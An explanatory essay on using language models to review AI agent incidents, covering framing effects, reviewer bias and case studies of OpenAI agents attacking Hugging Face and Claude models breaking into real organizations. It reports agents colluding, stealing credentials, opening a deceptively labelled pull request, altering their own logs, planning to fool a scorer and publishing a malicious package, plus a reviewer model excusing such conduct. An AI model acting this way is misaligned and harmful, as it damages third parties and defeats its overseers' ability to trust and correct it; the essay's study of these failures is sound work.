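# Language models as reviewers of AI incidents, and how framing changes their verdicts

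## What a model-written incident review is

An incident review is an account of how something went wrong. Model-written reviews usually cover failures by AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by operating other software. Another language model reads the record of the agent's work and writes the review. AI developers, safety institutes and outside investigators use these reviews because the records have grown too long for people to read.

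Suppose a company asks a coding agent to clear out old test data and forbids it to touch the customer database. The agent's script fails because it lacks permissions, so the agent runs it again with an administrator's password it found in a configuration file. The script wipes the customer database, because someone had entered the live server's address under "test". An investigator gives the whole record to a second model and asks, "What went wrong with the environment?" The model answers that a configuration file mislabelled the live server and that a password was stored where any program could read it. In a fresh session, the investigator supplies the same record and asks, "Did the agent break a rule?" The model answers that the agent used a password nobody had given it and deleted data it was forbidden to touch.

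Both answers are accurate, and different questions call for different facts. There is a problem if the investigator ends each session with the same question, "Was this an accident or a violation?", and gets "accident" in one and "violation" in the other.

Review tools in use contain questions that lean this way, often for good reason. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes a sample question for model reviewers about "environment misconfiguration preventing the agent from completing its task". In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) separate questions about the environment from questions about the AI system. They advise answering the environment questions first when the aim is to measure ability, since a broken tool can make a capable agent look incapable. But when an investigator wants to know whether an agent overstepped, the same question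 draws attention away from the agent's conduct.

The acting model is the model that deleted the database, and the reviewer is the model that reads the record afterwards. The verdict is the reviewer's conclusion about cause, intent, authorization or severity, as distinct from its account of the events.

### What the reviewer reads

A transcript is the record of one agent run. It holds the instructions, the tool calls (commands the agent sends to other software, such as a browser or a command line), their results and, where the developer keeps it, the model's written reasoning. This reasoning, called the chain of thought, is text the model produces before it acts or answers. It can be very informative. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites OpenAI models that reasoned openly about cheating on a task before they cheated. But written reasoning can be incomplete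 or dishonest, and the paper also warns that it does not always match the process that produced the action.

A transcript is also only part of the evidence. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have the exact model version, a log of recent changes to the system, and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it. In the database example, investigators could find out who entered the wrong address from the configuration file's edit history, but not from the transcript.

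Investigators turn to model reviewers because transcripts are so long. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking exercises by agents built on nine models, and many of those transcripts were as long as a novel. Newer runs are even longer. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed the intrusion that month. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long. A token is a word or part of a word, and a million tokens is very roughly 750,000 English words, which would take a person fifty hours to read once at 250 words a minute.

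Keyword searches are cheaper to run, but they miss too much. Dubois and colleagues searched runs in which agents had refused parts of a task for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". The search caught a few refusals, but reading by hand found others that contained none of the words, because models phrase refusals in many ways. A language model can recognize a refusal or a broken rule whatever the wording.

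### From outage postmortems to agent reviews

Software companies were writing incident reviews long before AI agents existed. Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the actions people took to resolve it, its root causes and the steps that should prevent a repeat. Engineers tend to dislike writing these reviews, which involves piecing together a timeline from chat messages and server logs, so language models looked like an obvious way to get a first draft.

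Datadog, which sells monitoring software, built an early drafting system. *How we optimized LLM use for cost, quality, and safety* (Le, Pieper and McGarvey, 2024) describes giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 entries from the company's incident tracker and the engineers' Slack discussions. The models recalled exact events well. People were better at describing next steps and the surrounding infrastructure, which Datadog had given the models no data about. The models also relied too heavily on early messages. A draft might repeat that an incident "affected all regions" after a later message had clarified that it affected only customers in one region.

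Those models are long obsolete, but newer models still recount events better than they explain them. In the March 2026 conference talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, described using the company's model Claude to investigate Claude's own outages. Palcuie called it superhuman at gathering evidence. One New Year's Eve, Claude investigated a burst of server errors and found that each failing request carried exactly 22 images. It traced the requests to about 200 accounts, and then to some 4,000 accounts opened in the same way, most of them still dormant. Claude concluded that this was fraud, whereas Palcuie would have filed the errors as an ordinary bug.

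Claude did much worse at explaining what the evidence meant. Anthropic's servers use a KV cache to store intermediate results for text that a model has already processed. When the cache fails, the servers have to process many prompts again, so Palcuie's graphs show the number of requests roughly doubling just as the errors appear. Shown such a graph, Claude repeatedly attributed the errors to a surge in demand and recommended more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. A written note about caches fixed that confusion, but Claude still tended to mistake correlation for cause. Its postmortem drafts similarly named a single root cause where engineers saw several contributing ones. Palcuie's team now tells Claude to insert a "todo" for a human wherever it is uncertain, and doesn't treat a postmortem as official until people have resolved every todo.

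Outage engineers can easily test a causal claim by undoing the suspected change and watching whether the errors stop. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes about 44 tests that had stopped running, which Claude linked to a feature switch that someone had turned on that morning. An engineer can test such a link by turning the switch off again. The nearest equivalent for an agent's behaviour is resampling, which means running the model again from a chosen point in the transcript, often after an edit, to see whether it acts differently. If the agent in the example still tries to use the password when the configuration file has the correct address, the wrong label does not explain that choice.

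Google's postmortem format is blameless, meaning it assumes that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on what they knew. This assumption encourages engineers to report their mistakes. It does not carry over to the review of an AI agent, because the investigator may need to find out whether the agent acted in good faith.

### The four parts of a review

A full review contains a timeline, a cause, a finding about intent or authorization, and a severity rating. Readers can check some of these much more thoroughly than others.

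The timeline is the easiest part to check, because a person can look up whether the agent opened the configuration file before it ran the script. Dubois and colleagues note that model reviewers sometimes report content that is plainly absent from a transcript, and they recommend making the reviewer cite the passages it relies on. Citations help less with omissions, since a timeline in which every entry is correct can still leave out the moment when the agent went looking for a password.

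Causes are harder, because an incident normally has several. Ezell and colleagues sort them into system factors (training, standing instructions, the code around the model), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information available) and cognitive errors (observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly). The mislabelled address is a contextual factor, and the agent's failure to check where its script pointed is a cognitive error. An investigator can confirm from the record that both were present, and can use resampling to test how much each mattered. Which one should be called *the* cause depends partly on what the investigator can fix.

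Some causes lie outside the transcript. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wants investigators of serious incidents to check whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. A reviewer that has only the transcript can only guess whether they did.

Reviews often discuss authorization and intent in the same paragraph, but they are separate. Authorization concerns what somebody permitted. A reviewer can quote the permission from the record but has to interpret its scope, such as whether permission to clean up a server includes permission to use a password found on it. Intent concerns what the agent was trying to do and what it understood. The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls a harmful action misalignment if the system knew that it violated the user's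 intent and went ahead anyway, and a mistake if the system did not realize that it was causing harm. This difference matters in practice because a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them may be enough for a confused agent, while an agent trying to get past its overseers will look for a way around the filter.

A transcript alone seldom settles intent, because the same action can have many motives. The essay lists ten alarming behaviours for which researchers later found more innocent explanations. In one, models solving mathematics problems disabled the mechanism that would have shut them down, even when told to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models were confused about which instruction came first, and the behaviour disappeared once the prompt said that shutdown took priority. Even such explanations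 can't be checked against a known correct answer, so *Model Incrimination*, a paper on these investigations, relies on independent experiments that support the same conclusion. Investigators can also cut the transcript at a chosen point and ask the acting model there about what it did. They have to weigh its reply like any other evidence.

Severity mixes fact and judgement more visibly. The number of deleted records and the existence of a backup are facts, though the backup may not appear in the transcript. The rating also depends on what might have happened. Ezell and colleagues use the OECD's distinction between an incident, which leads to harm, and a hazard, which could plausibly have done so. If the script had failed a second time, the database would have survived, but the agent's choices would have been the same. People disagree about how serious that is. For subjective labels such as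 harmfulness, Dubois and colleagues call for several human raters to set the standard that a model reviewer has to meet.

### How a verdict can lean

The parts of a review that rest on judgement are also the most exposed to influences that have nothing to do with the incident.

A framing effect is a change in the verdict caused by how the investigator asks the question, when the evidence stays the same. The two sessions about the deleted database are an example. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict changes when only the framing changes.

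Omitted context is evidence that bears on the verdict but was missing from the reviewer's input. If the investigator supplies the tool calls without the instructions, nothing in the input shows that the customer database was off limits. The verdict may be reasonable given that input and still be wrong.

Self-attribution bias is a reviewer's tendency to judge an action more leniently when the conversation presents it as the reviewer's own. The database deletion, for example, might appear in the reviewer's context as its own previous turn or as the work of another agent. The action is identical in both cases, so any difference in the verdict comes from the attribution.

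A model shows self-preference when it rates its own output, or output from its own model family, higher than the quality warrants. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share training methods or data. Unlike self-attribution bias, self-preference can occur even when the conversation doesn't name an author, since a reviewer may favour a familiar style.

### Random error and bias

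Language models usually produce text with some randomness, so a reviewer can give different verdicts on the same transcript and question. Repeating the review and taking the majority verdict helps. Suppose careful human judges agree that the database deletion was a violation, and a reviewer, asked in neutral terms, returns "violation" in 70 runs out of 100. The majority verdict of eleven independent runs would then be right about 92 percent of the time.

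Now suppose that the question about the environment lowers each run's chance of being right from 70 percent to 40. The majority of eleven runs is then right only about 25 percent of the time, which is worse than a single run, because every run is biased in the same direction and the vote amplifies the bias. The figures are invented, but the same thing happens with any yes-or-no verdict when bias pushes the chance of a right answer below one half. Dubois and colleagues recommend repeated runs to measure how much a reviewer's answers vary, and separate checks for known biases, such as a preference for long outputs or for the reviewer's own, because these biases differ from one dataset to the next.

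Randomness also raises the flip rate. A reviewer that returns "violation" 70 percent of the time will give different verdicts in 42 percent of pairs of runs, even when the wording is identical. A flip rate of 42 percent between two framings would therefore be no evidence of a framing effect in that reviewer. The experimenter needs to compare the flip rate with the rate of disagreement between identical questions, or check whether the verdicts change mostly in one direction.

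Many investigators use structured elicitation, which means asking the model a fixed set of questions instead of requesting an open-ended account. This makes reviews easier to compare because the questions are worded the same way for every transcript. But if one question favors blaming the environment, it will bias every review in that direction, and readers could easily mistake the close agreement between reviews for accuracy.

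## GPT-5.6 Sol as analyst of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages through a shared service for installing software. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they used the messages to look for ways to cheat. Some 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between July 11 and July 13, they got deep into its servers with the help of credentials they had found online. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI found evidence of its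 agents' involvement on July 20 and disclosed it the next day.

Roughly 95 percent of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the other 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. Outside investigators later used Sol to read the transcripts and find out what the agents had done and why.

### How the investigation worked

Wijk and colleagues were a team of three, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, all including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. Even if each transcript were only a million tokens long, one person working full time would need more than thirty years to read them all.

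The investigators therefore had Sol agents analyse the transcripts, often by managing large trees of sub-agents. For a typical "sweep", the investigators chose a behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to warn them. Sol went through every transcript in sections, listed the most relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another Sol agent then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the others, looked up context in the transcripts, and wrote a document on how common the behaviour was, with the most noteworthy examples. The team ran twelve such sweeps over the whole set, as well as many other analyses.

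The analysis used about $400,000 of API credits (prepaid access to a model), which OpenAI supplied for free. OpenAI also raised the team's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The Sol agents wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators read what they could and checked selected passages by hand, but they didn't have time to make much use of the write-ups from three of the twelve sweeps.

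Most findings therefore went through two model readings before a person saw them. An entry that Sol did not list in the first reading was unlikely to turn up in the second. A person who then checked the write-up against the transcripts would mostly see passages Sol had picked out.

### Errors the investigators caught

Some of Sol's errors were plain mistakes about the data. One agent left a lot of data out of an early draft of a chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third, which the team had asked to look for anything interesting, returned many claims that proved unfounded when checked, along with some real examples of conflict between agents. Wijk and colleagues expect that they have missed other errors.

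Two small checks suggest how often Sol missed things or raised false alarms. On the second visit, the team drew 100 messages at random from the board and asked an agent to find the transcripts in which other agents had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the agent identified the writers of three. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more carefully and identified six. A separate sweep for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. False alarms are much easier to deal with than misses, because a person can read ten cases in an afternoon but can't read a thousand transcripts to find the ones a sweep missed.

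Sol did far better on a task where the team could test the answers. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators and their Sol agents built a method for estimating them from moments when an agent had looked up the time. They tested the method by hiding a known time and having the method predict it. The median error was 12 seconds over about 139,000 such tests. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them. The method could be off by hours in stretches with few known times. The team had no similar test for whether Sol had judged an agent's honesty correctly.

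The write-ups were also long and often difficult to understand, and they often failed to highlight the most important findings. Changing the prompts improved the results somewhat, but in practice the investigators had to defer substantially to the agents. The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

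### The malicious pull request

The most revealing failure concerned a draft pull request that an agent opened, using stolen credentials, in one of Hugging Face's private code repositories. A pull request is a proposal to change a program's code, and opening one often causes a company's servers to run automated tests on the new code. OpenAI describes what appears to be the same pull request, dated July 13, and reports that it caused Hugging Face's testing system to run code that sent out a network signal. The agent had labelled the pull request "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge" (CI, or continuous integration, is the automated testing), and nobody merged it into Hugging Face's software.

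Wijk and colleagues present this episode as representative of the most severe attempts they found to deceive people. But the Sol agent that wrote it up did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive, and the investigators judged its account substantially misleading.

They then asked a second Sol agent to review the episode. It answered that the first may have *overstated* the concern. It argued that the agent that opened the pull request had approval from "the board" and might also have had approval from the repository's owner.

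Neither argument is convincing. The board consisted of other agents taking part in the attack, and they had no authority over Hugging Face's code. An agent working with stolen credentials also had little reason to think it had the owner's permission, and an agent with permission would not have needed a misleading label.

Both reviewers seem to have got the events roughly right, but they misjudged authorization and intent. The first left out the most important fact about the episode, and the second supplied an excuse. The second opinion took the investigators further from a sound verdict because it came from the same model and had the same bias.

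Wijk and colleagues found that Sol "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. The appeal to the board's approval fits this finding well. Several agents in the attack treated the board as an authority, asking it for consent or reporting problems to it instead of to a human. After reading a very long transcript full of such reasoning, a reviewer may start to treat the board's approval as permission too. This explanation is a guess. The investigators did not compare Sol's verdicts with and without the agents' reasoning, and one episode can't show how often this happens.

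A charitable reading can also be correct. In another transcript, an agent chose a way of loading code because it would be "less suspicious". A Sol reviewer pointed out that the context concerned an automated filter, so the agent probably didn't have a human observer in mind. This matches the investigators' broader finding that agents often tried to get past automated checks but very rarely reasoned about deceiving people.

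But that broader finding also came from Sol's sweeps. If Sol plays down deception when it describes a case, it may also fail to list such cases or rate them low. The conclusion that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is therefore one of the least secure in the investigation. The investigators acknowledge that their scans could have missed stronger examples. OpenAI researchers told them that separate monitoring had found nothing notable so far. This offers some support, but the monitoring work was unfinished and OpenAI was examining its own models.

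### Sol as reviewer and participant

The last set of transcripts that OpenAI supplied included 122 from agents running on Sol, the same model that reviewed them. Nearly all the rest came from agents running on another OpenAI model.

Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that Sol had lied to them or deliberately misled them. They noted that AI agents are known to lie sometimes, and that Sol in particular had cooperated extensively with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted. They also noted that reading about that cooperation might have made colluding with other agents more salient to Sol during the review. They saw no specific case of lying but were not confident that they would have noticed one. A person could expose a false summary only by reading the transcript behind it, and the team had brought in Sol because they could not read most of the transcripts themselves.

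The errors the investigators caught don't show whether Sol was trying to deceive them. Its mild summaries of the pull request could have come from a reviewer protecting the agents or from one that had absorbed their point of view. Other mistakes look like ordinary unreliability, since inventing differences between two datasets and leaving data out of a chart did nothing for the agents. The investigators also worried that Sol had exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, which would make the incident look more alarming. Carelessness and a tendency to adopt the agents' viewpoint are enough to explain all of this, but they don't rule out a plan to deceive.

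The summaries of the pull request also cannot show that Sol favoured OpenAI's models, because nobody tested for self-preference by giving it the same conduct under another developer's name. Using another developer's model as the reviewer would have removed one source of suspicion, but OpenAI would presumably have had to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, and that model might well have refused to review them. Even Sol's standard filters for hacking content interfered with the work until OpenAI switched them off for the team.

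### How the scope framed the inquiry

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they meant for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the key actions, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
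7. Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six closely follow questions that METR proposed for such investigations in a July blog post. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out three other topics from the same post: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and how to correct it. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

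According to The Decoder, the team could examine the agents' motives but not how training had produced those motives, although METR wanted investigations of serious incidents to cover both.

The seventh question is close to "What went wrong with the environment?" It was worth asking, and Wijk and colleagues gave a useful answer. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs are impossible to exploit with the intended flaw, and an agent with an impossible task has a strong incentive to search widely for a way to cheat. But none of the questions covered whether training had also contributed. The investigators' report therefore describes the benchmark's role in detail and contains almost nothing about how OpenAI had trained the agents. Readers could easily conclude that the benchmark mattered more, but the investigators were not free to compare the two.

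The dates had a similar effect. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. The period excluded the agents' use of improvised message boards in training, which had been going on since May, and their break-in to more of OpenAI's own infrastructure on July 19.

The team also could not run experiments on the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. So nobody could resample the model from the moment it found the message board, or change its instructions to see whether it would still have joined in. The investigators had to infer its motives from what it had written at the time.

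### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

The investigators received about 80 transcripts on their first visit and about 200 more later. OpenAI had assembled these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domains. Even a careful search by OpenAI did not find most of the writers of the fifteen messages in this set. A larger OpenAI check suggested that the 285 transcripts held only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. The investigators wrote in their second draft that they could be missing important events, and OpenAI invited them back for a third visit.

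This time OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. It had selected them with a simple search for agents that had interacted with the main message board, whether or not they had anything to do with Hugging Face. The team repeated its test with 100 new messages, and Sol matched 99 of them to an agent in the combined set.

The larger set changed the investigators' account of events as well as their figures. They had taken "PHASEONE" in the messages to mean a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others. After the second visit they had been very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. Now they could see which agent had written each message and which had acted on it, and they pieced together several large projects in which agents built on one another's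 work. They also found that the attack on Hugging Face had grown out of a much wider effort to fool ExploitGym's automated scorer.

The 285 transcripts were chosen for signs of the intrusion, so they will tend to overrepresent agents that took part in the break-in and leave out others whose work led up to it. A reviewer could summarize all of them accurately and still misjudge how the attack began.

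Some findings still rest on the smaller set. The team ran Sol over only 10 to 30 transcripts to establish whether agents knew the attack was out of bounds. That is too few to reliably estimate the percentage that knew, but the agents' own words are good evidence that some did. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another concluded that the uploads to Hugging Face were malicious and stayed out of the attack.

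### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, August 26. The investigators had not seen it beforehand, though OpenAI had drawn on their work. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the investigators' was 91, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's report covered a longer period, from the first signs of trouble in the spring to the response in late July, and included the training, which the outside team could not examine.

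The two reports give different motives for the attack. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for ExploitGym answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI kept to that explanation in August, writing that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But the agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they didn't simply submit the flag. OpenAI's version actually ran no such check. On this account, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

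Sol labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. Sol judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 percent of the agents and solutions or records for about 30 percent. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The order of events is stronger evidence that agents mainly wanted the scorer, since those that could already produce the answer had less reason to steal it. The motive matters for a verdict on intent because copying an answer is cheating, while studying the scorer in order to fool it is also planning to deceive whoever checks the work.

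The reports also make conflicting factual claims about agents altering their own records. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, but the investigators found altered entries in about 7 percent of their transcripts. These alterations all appeared to be small tests, and an earlier, more general search for deception had missed them.

OpenAI's report is the only source on training. The company reviewed millions of earlier runs and found that cheating had become more common during the training that led to the research model. In one case, an agent asked to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy it instead, and the training process rewarded the result. OpenAI also found that impossible tasks had played a large part. In its version of the benchmark, 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 percent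 of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The report also contains facts that the agreed questions would not have uncovered. On June 27, staff traced an alert to ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board, and the on-call team advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Axios put such signs in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The alert falls within the dates the outside team covered, but the team was not allowed to examine OpenAI's safeguards.

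OpenAI's interpretations are harder to check, however. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's postmortem contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models. Forlini noted that it also leaves out the prompt that researchers gave the agents. People can't have read millions of runs, so OpenAI's findings about training presumably depend on model reviewers too. The company attributes these findings to its "latest research techniques" and reports none of the reviewers' mistakes. The outside investigators described their reviewers' mistakes, which makes them look less reliable by comparison.

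### Critics of the terms

Critics argued that OpenAI had too much control over the investigation for it to be independent. The company had set the dates, agreed the questions, and supplied both the data and the model that analysed it. It could also remove non-public information from the published text and decide whether to invite the same people next time. Some critics wanted outside investigators to have a right of access like that of the US agency that investigates air crashes. Others objected mainly to the use of Sol, arguing that a method that relies on the honesty of a model under investigation would fail when that model was trying to hide something.

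Wijk and colleagues took no payment apart from the free credits. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise. OpenAI limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so some of the published excerpts are paraphrases. Their private report to the company had more than a hundred verbatim excerpts.

They also worried that companies might stop inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and they write that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. But they stand by their substantive claims, and they praise OpenAI for bringing them in while its own inquiry was still running.

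The growth of the dataset supports their defence. The team said in writing that its evidence was incomplete, and OpenAI responded by providing nearly all the relevant transcripts. OpenAI is unlikely to have done so if it wanted to hide the agents' conduct that week. But the agreement excluded some questions that the extra transcripts could not resolve, and the critics have the stronger case on those.

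### AI judgement and human experts

Before the incident, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, found that AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts. In a later summary, METR (2026) said that when progress was easy to verify, agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker when a task called for strategic judgement or for modelling an adversary.

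An incident review requires both software skill and the ability to model an adversary. Sol did well at reconstructing the times of thousands of actions, which is software work with answers that a program can test. But to understand the label on the pull request, a reviewer has to ask what the agent wanted Hugging Face's staff to believe. METR's finding concerned the agents of early 2026, but the investigators saw the same weakness in Sol that summer.

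Wijk and colleagues still defend using the model, writing that without AI a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They say they are less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

With a few more weeks, the three investigators could have read the write-ups they had to skip and checked more of Sol's anecdotes against the full transcripts. They would still have needed AI, because reading everything would have taken one person decades.

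## Questioning the model that acted

The Hugging Face investigators could not question the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had encrypted it. That same month, Anthropic discovered that its own models had broken into real organizations. It still had the models, so its researchers could reopen a transcript at any point, ask the model what it thought it was doing, and rerun it with different evidence. Less than six weeks after its first report, Anthropic changed its verdict, largely because it had stopped taking the models' stated beliefs at face value.

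### The July verdict

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes three cases in which a Claude model got into a real organization's systems. All three began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine on a made-up network and retrieve a flag. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises.

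Claude Opus 4.7 worked on an exercise about a fictional company with the same name as a real one. In four runs, it had trouble with the intended target, came across the real company's website and attacked that instead. It got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, and in one run it also deleted a user's account.

Claude Mythos 5 found a document with instructions for a fictional company's developers to install a Python package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and wait for the company to install it. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and the email providers it tried required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. Eventually it found a free provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen real systems installed the package before PyPI removed it,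 and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down. It searched for the target online, scanned roughly 9,000 others, and broke into an unrelated company's application. Later in the run it recognized that the company was real and stopped.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs a model through a test. The models had been told they were offline and had concluded, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were part of the simulation. None of them had pursued a goal of its own. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without prompting.

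This verdict depended on claims about what Claude believed. The July report states as fact that Claude believed the package registry was simulated, based on Claude's chain of thought. But early in the run, the same chain of thought shows Mythos 5 reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all, partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. Anthropic reported all this and criticized the lengths to which Mythos 5 had gone, but gave these facts little weight in the overall verdict.

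The report also invokes the blameless postmortem. Anthropic wrote that it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. That is a sensible way to choose fixes, but like the question "What went wrong with the environment?", it leads reviewers to focus on faults in the environment.

### The September verdict

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, still described a failure of operational security but added two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic had not yet determined how far the models had worked out that they were online, or whether they had knowingly disregarded the signs.

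The August post also reports that Anthropic now asks its testing partners to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If a real web page loads, an instruction still applies, but a description turns out to be false, and the model then has to decide what else in the prompt is wrong.

Anthropic fully reversed its position on September 9, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It now attributed the models' conduct to "biased reasoning", meaning they read evidence selectively in ways that justified what they were doing, and to "recklessness", meaning they kept working on the task even when this could cause harm. It called the behaviour more severe than anything it had previously reported in its models. It also conceded that in July it should not have made such strong claims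 about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

Anthropic's finding on intent changed between July and September. The July report treated the models as mistaken about where they were. By September, Anthropic thought that at least Mythos 5 had been given ample evidence of where it really was and had explained it away. The account of events barely changed, apart from a fourth incident that the first search had missed. Anthropic also kept its operational explanation, that proper isolation would have prevented all four.

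A separate case made the operational explanation look less complete, because AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access during testing. On August 4, AISI reported that the model had overstepped the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organizations.

### How follow-up questions work

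Anthropic asked its models follow-up questions at moments of interest in each incident, such as when Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package. The researchers deleted everything after the chosen moment, inserted a question from a human, and let the model reply as though someone had interrupted the run. Because replies vary, they sampled many and used other language models to sort them into categories such as "acknowledges real-world harm". They then moved the cutoff or reworded the question and compared the replies.

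This has an advantage over interviewing an agent after the event. The model can see the earlier part of the run but not the outcome, so it can't tailor its story to what the investigators later discovered. But the question itself gives the model new evidence. No human had spoken during these runs, so a message asking whether real people might be affected gives the model a reason to wonder, and its answer may reflect the question more than anything it thought earlier.

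The model's reply is also newly generated text, and Anthropic acknowledges that it reveals the model's motive only if the model knows why it acted and reports this honestly. Anthropic names sensitivity to wording as one of the method's most significant limitations. A general question such as "What's going on?" frequently got a different response from a pointed one such as "Are you connected to the real internet?"

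Anthropic gives no figures for that pair, but its questions to Opus 4.7 show how much the answers can depend on the form of the question. Asked whether its target was a real operating company, the model answered yes in 89 percent of samples and was unsure in the rest. Asked whether it had authorization to access the system, it answered yes in 75 percent and was unsure in the rest. When asked more openly what the system was, and told to divide its probability among three possibilities, it gave an average of 47 percent to a real company that had an arrangement with the organizers, 27 percent to something built for the exercise, and 25 percent to a real company with no connection to the exercise.

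An investigator who asked only about authorization would record that the agent thought it had permission, while one who asked only what the system was would record that the agent continued despite a one-in-four chance that it was stealing from a stranger. These are very different findings on intent, though both come from the same model at the same stage of the same attack.

A plain yes to the authorization question is also weak evidence of how badly an agent behaved. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work, and it eventually broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic is less worried about this run than about the others, largely because of those attempts to give up. Yet this model claimed authorization in 100 percent of its answers,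 more often than Opus 4.7 did.

### When Mythos 5 admitted possible harm

Mythos 5's answers depended heavily on when it was asked. Shortly after it committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in as many as 88 percent of answers. By about action 250, out of nearly 1,900, the rate had fallen to roughly 15 percent. It was close to zero when the package went live and the harm became most concrete.

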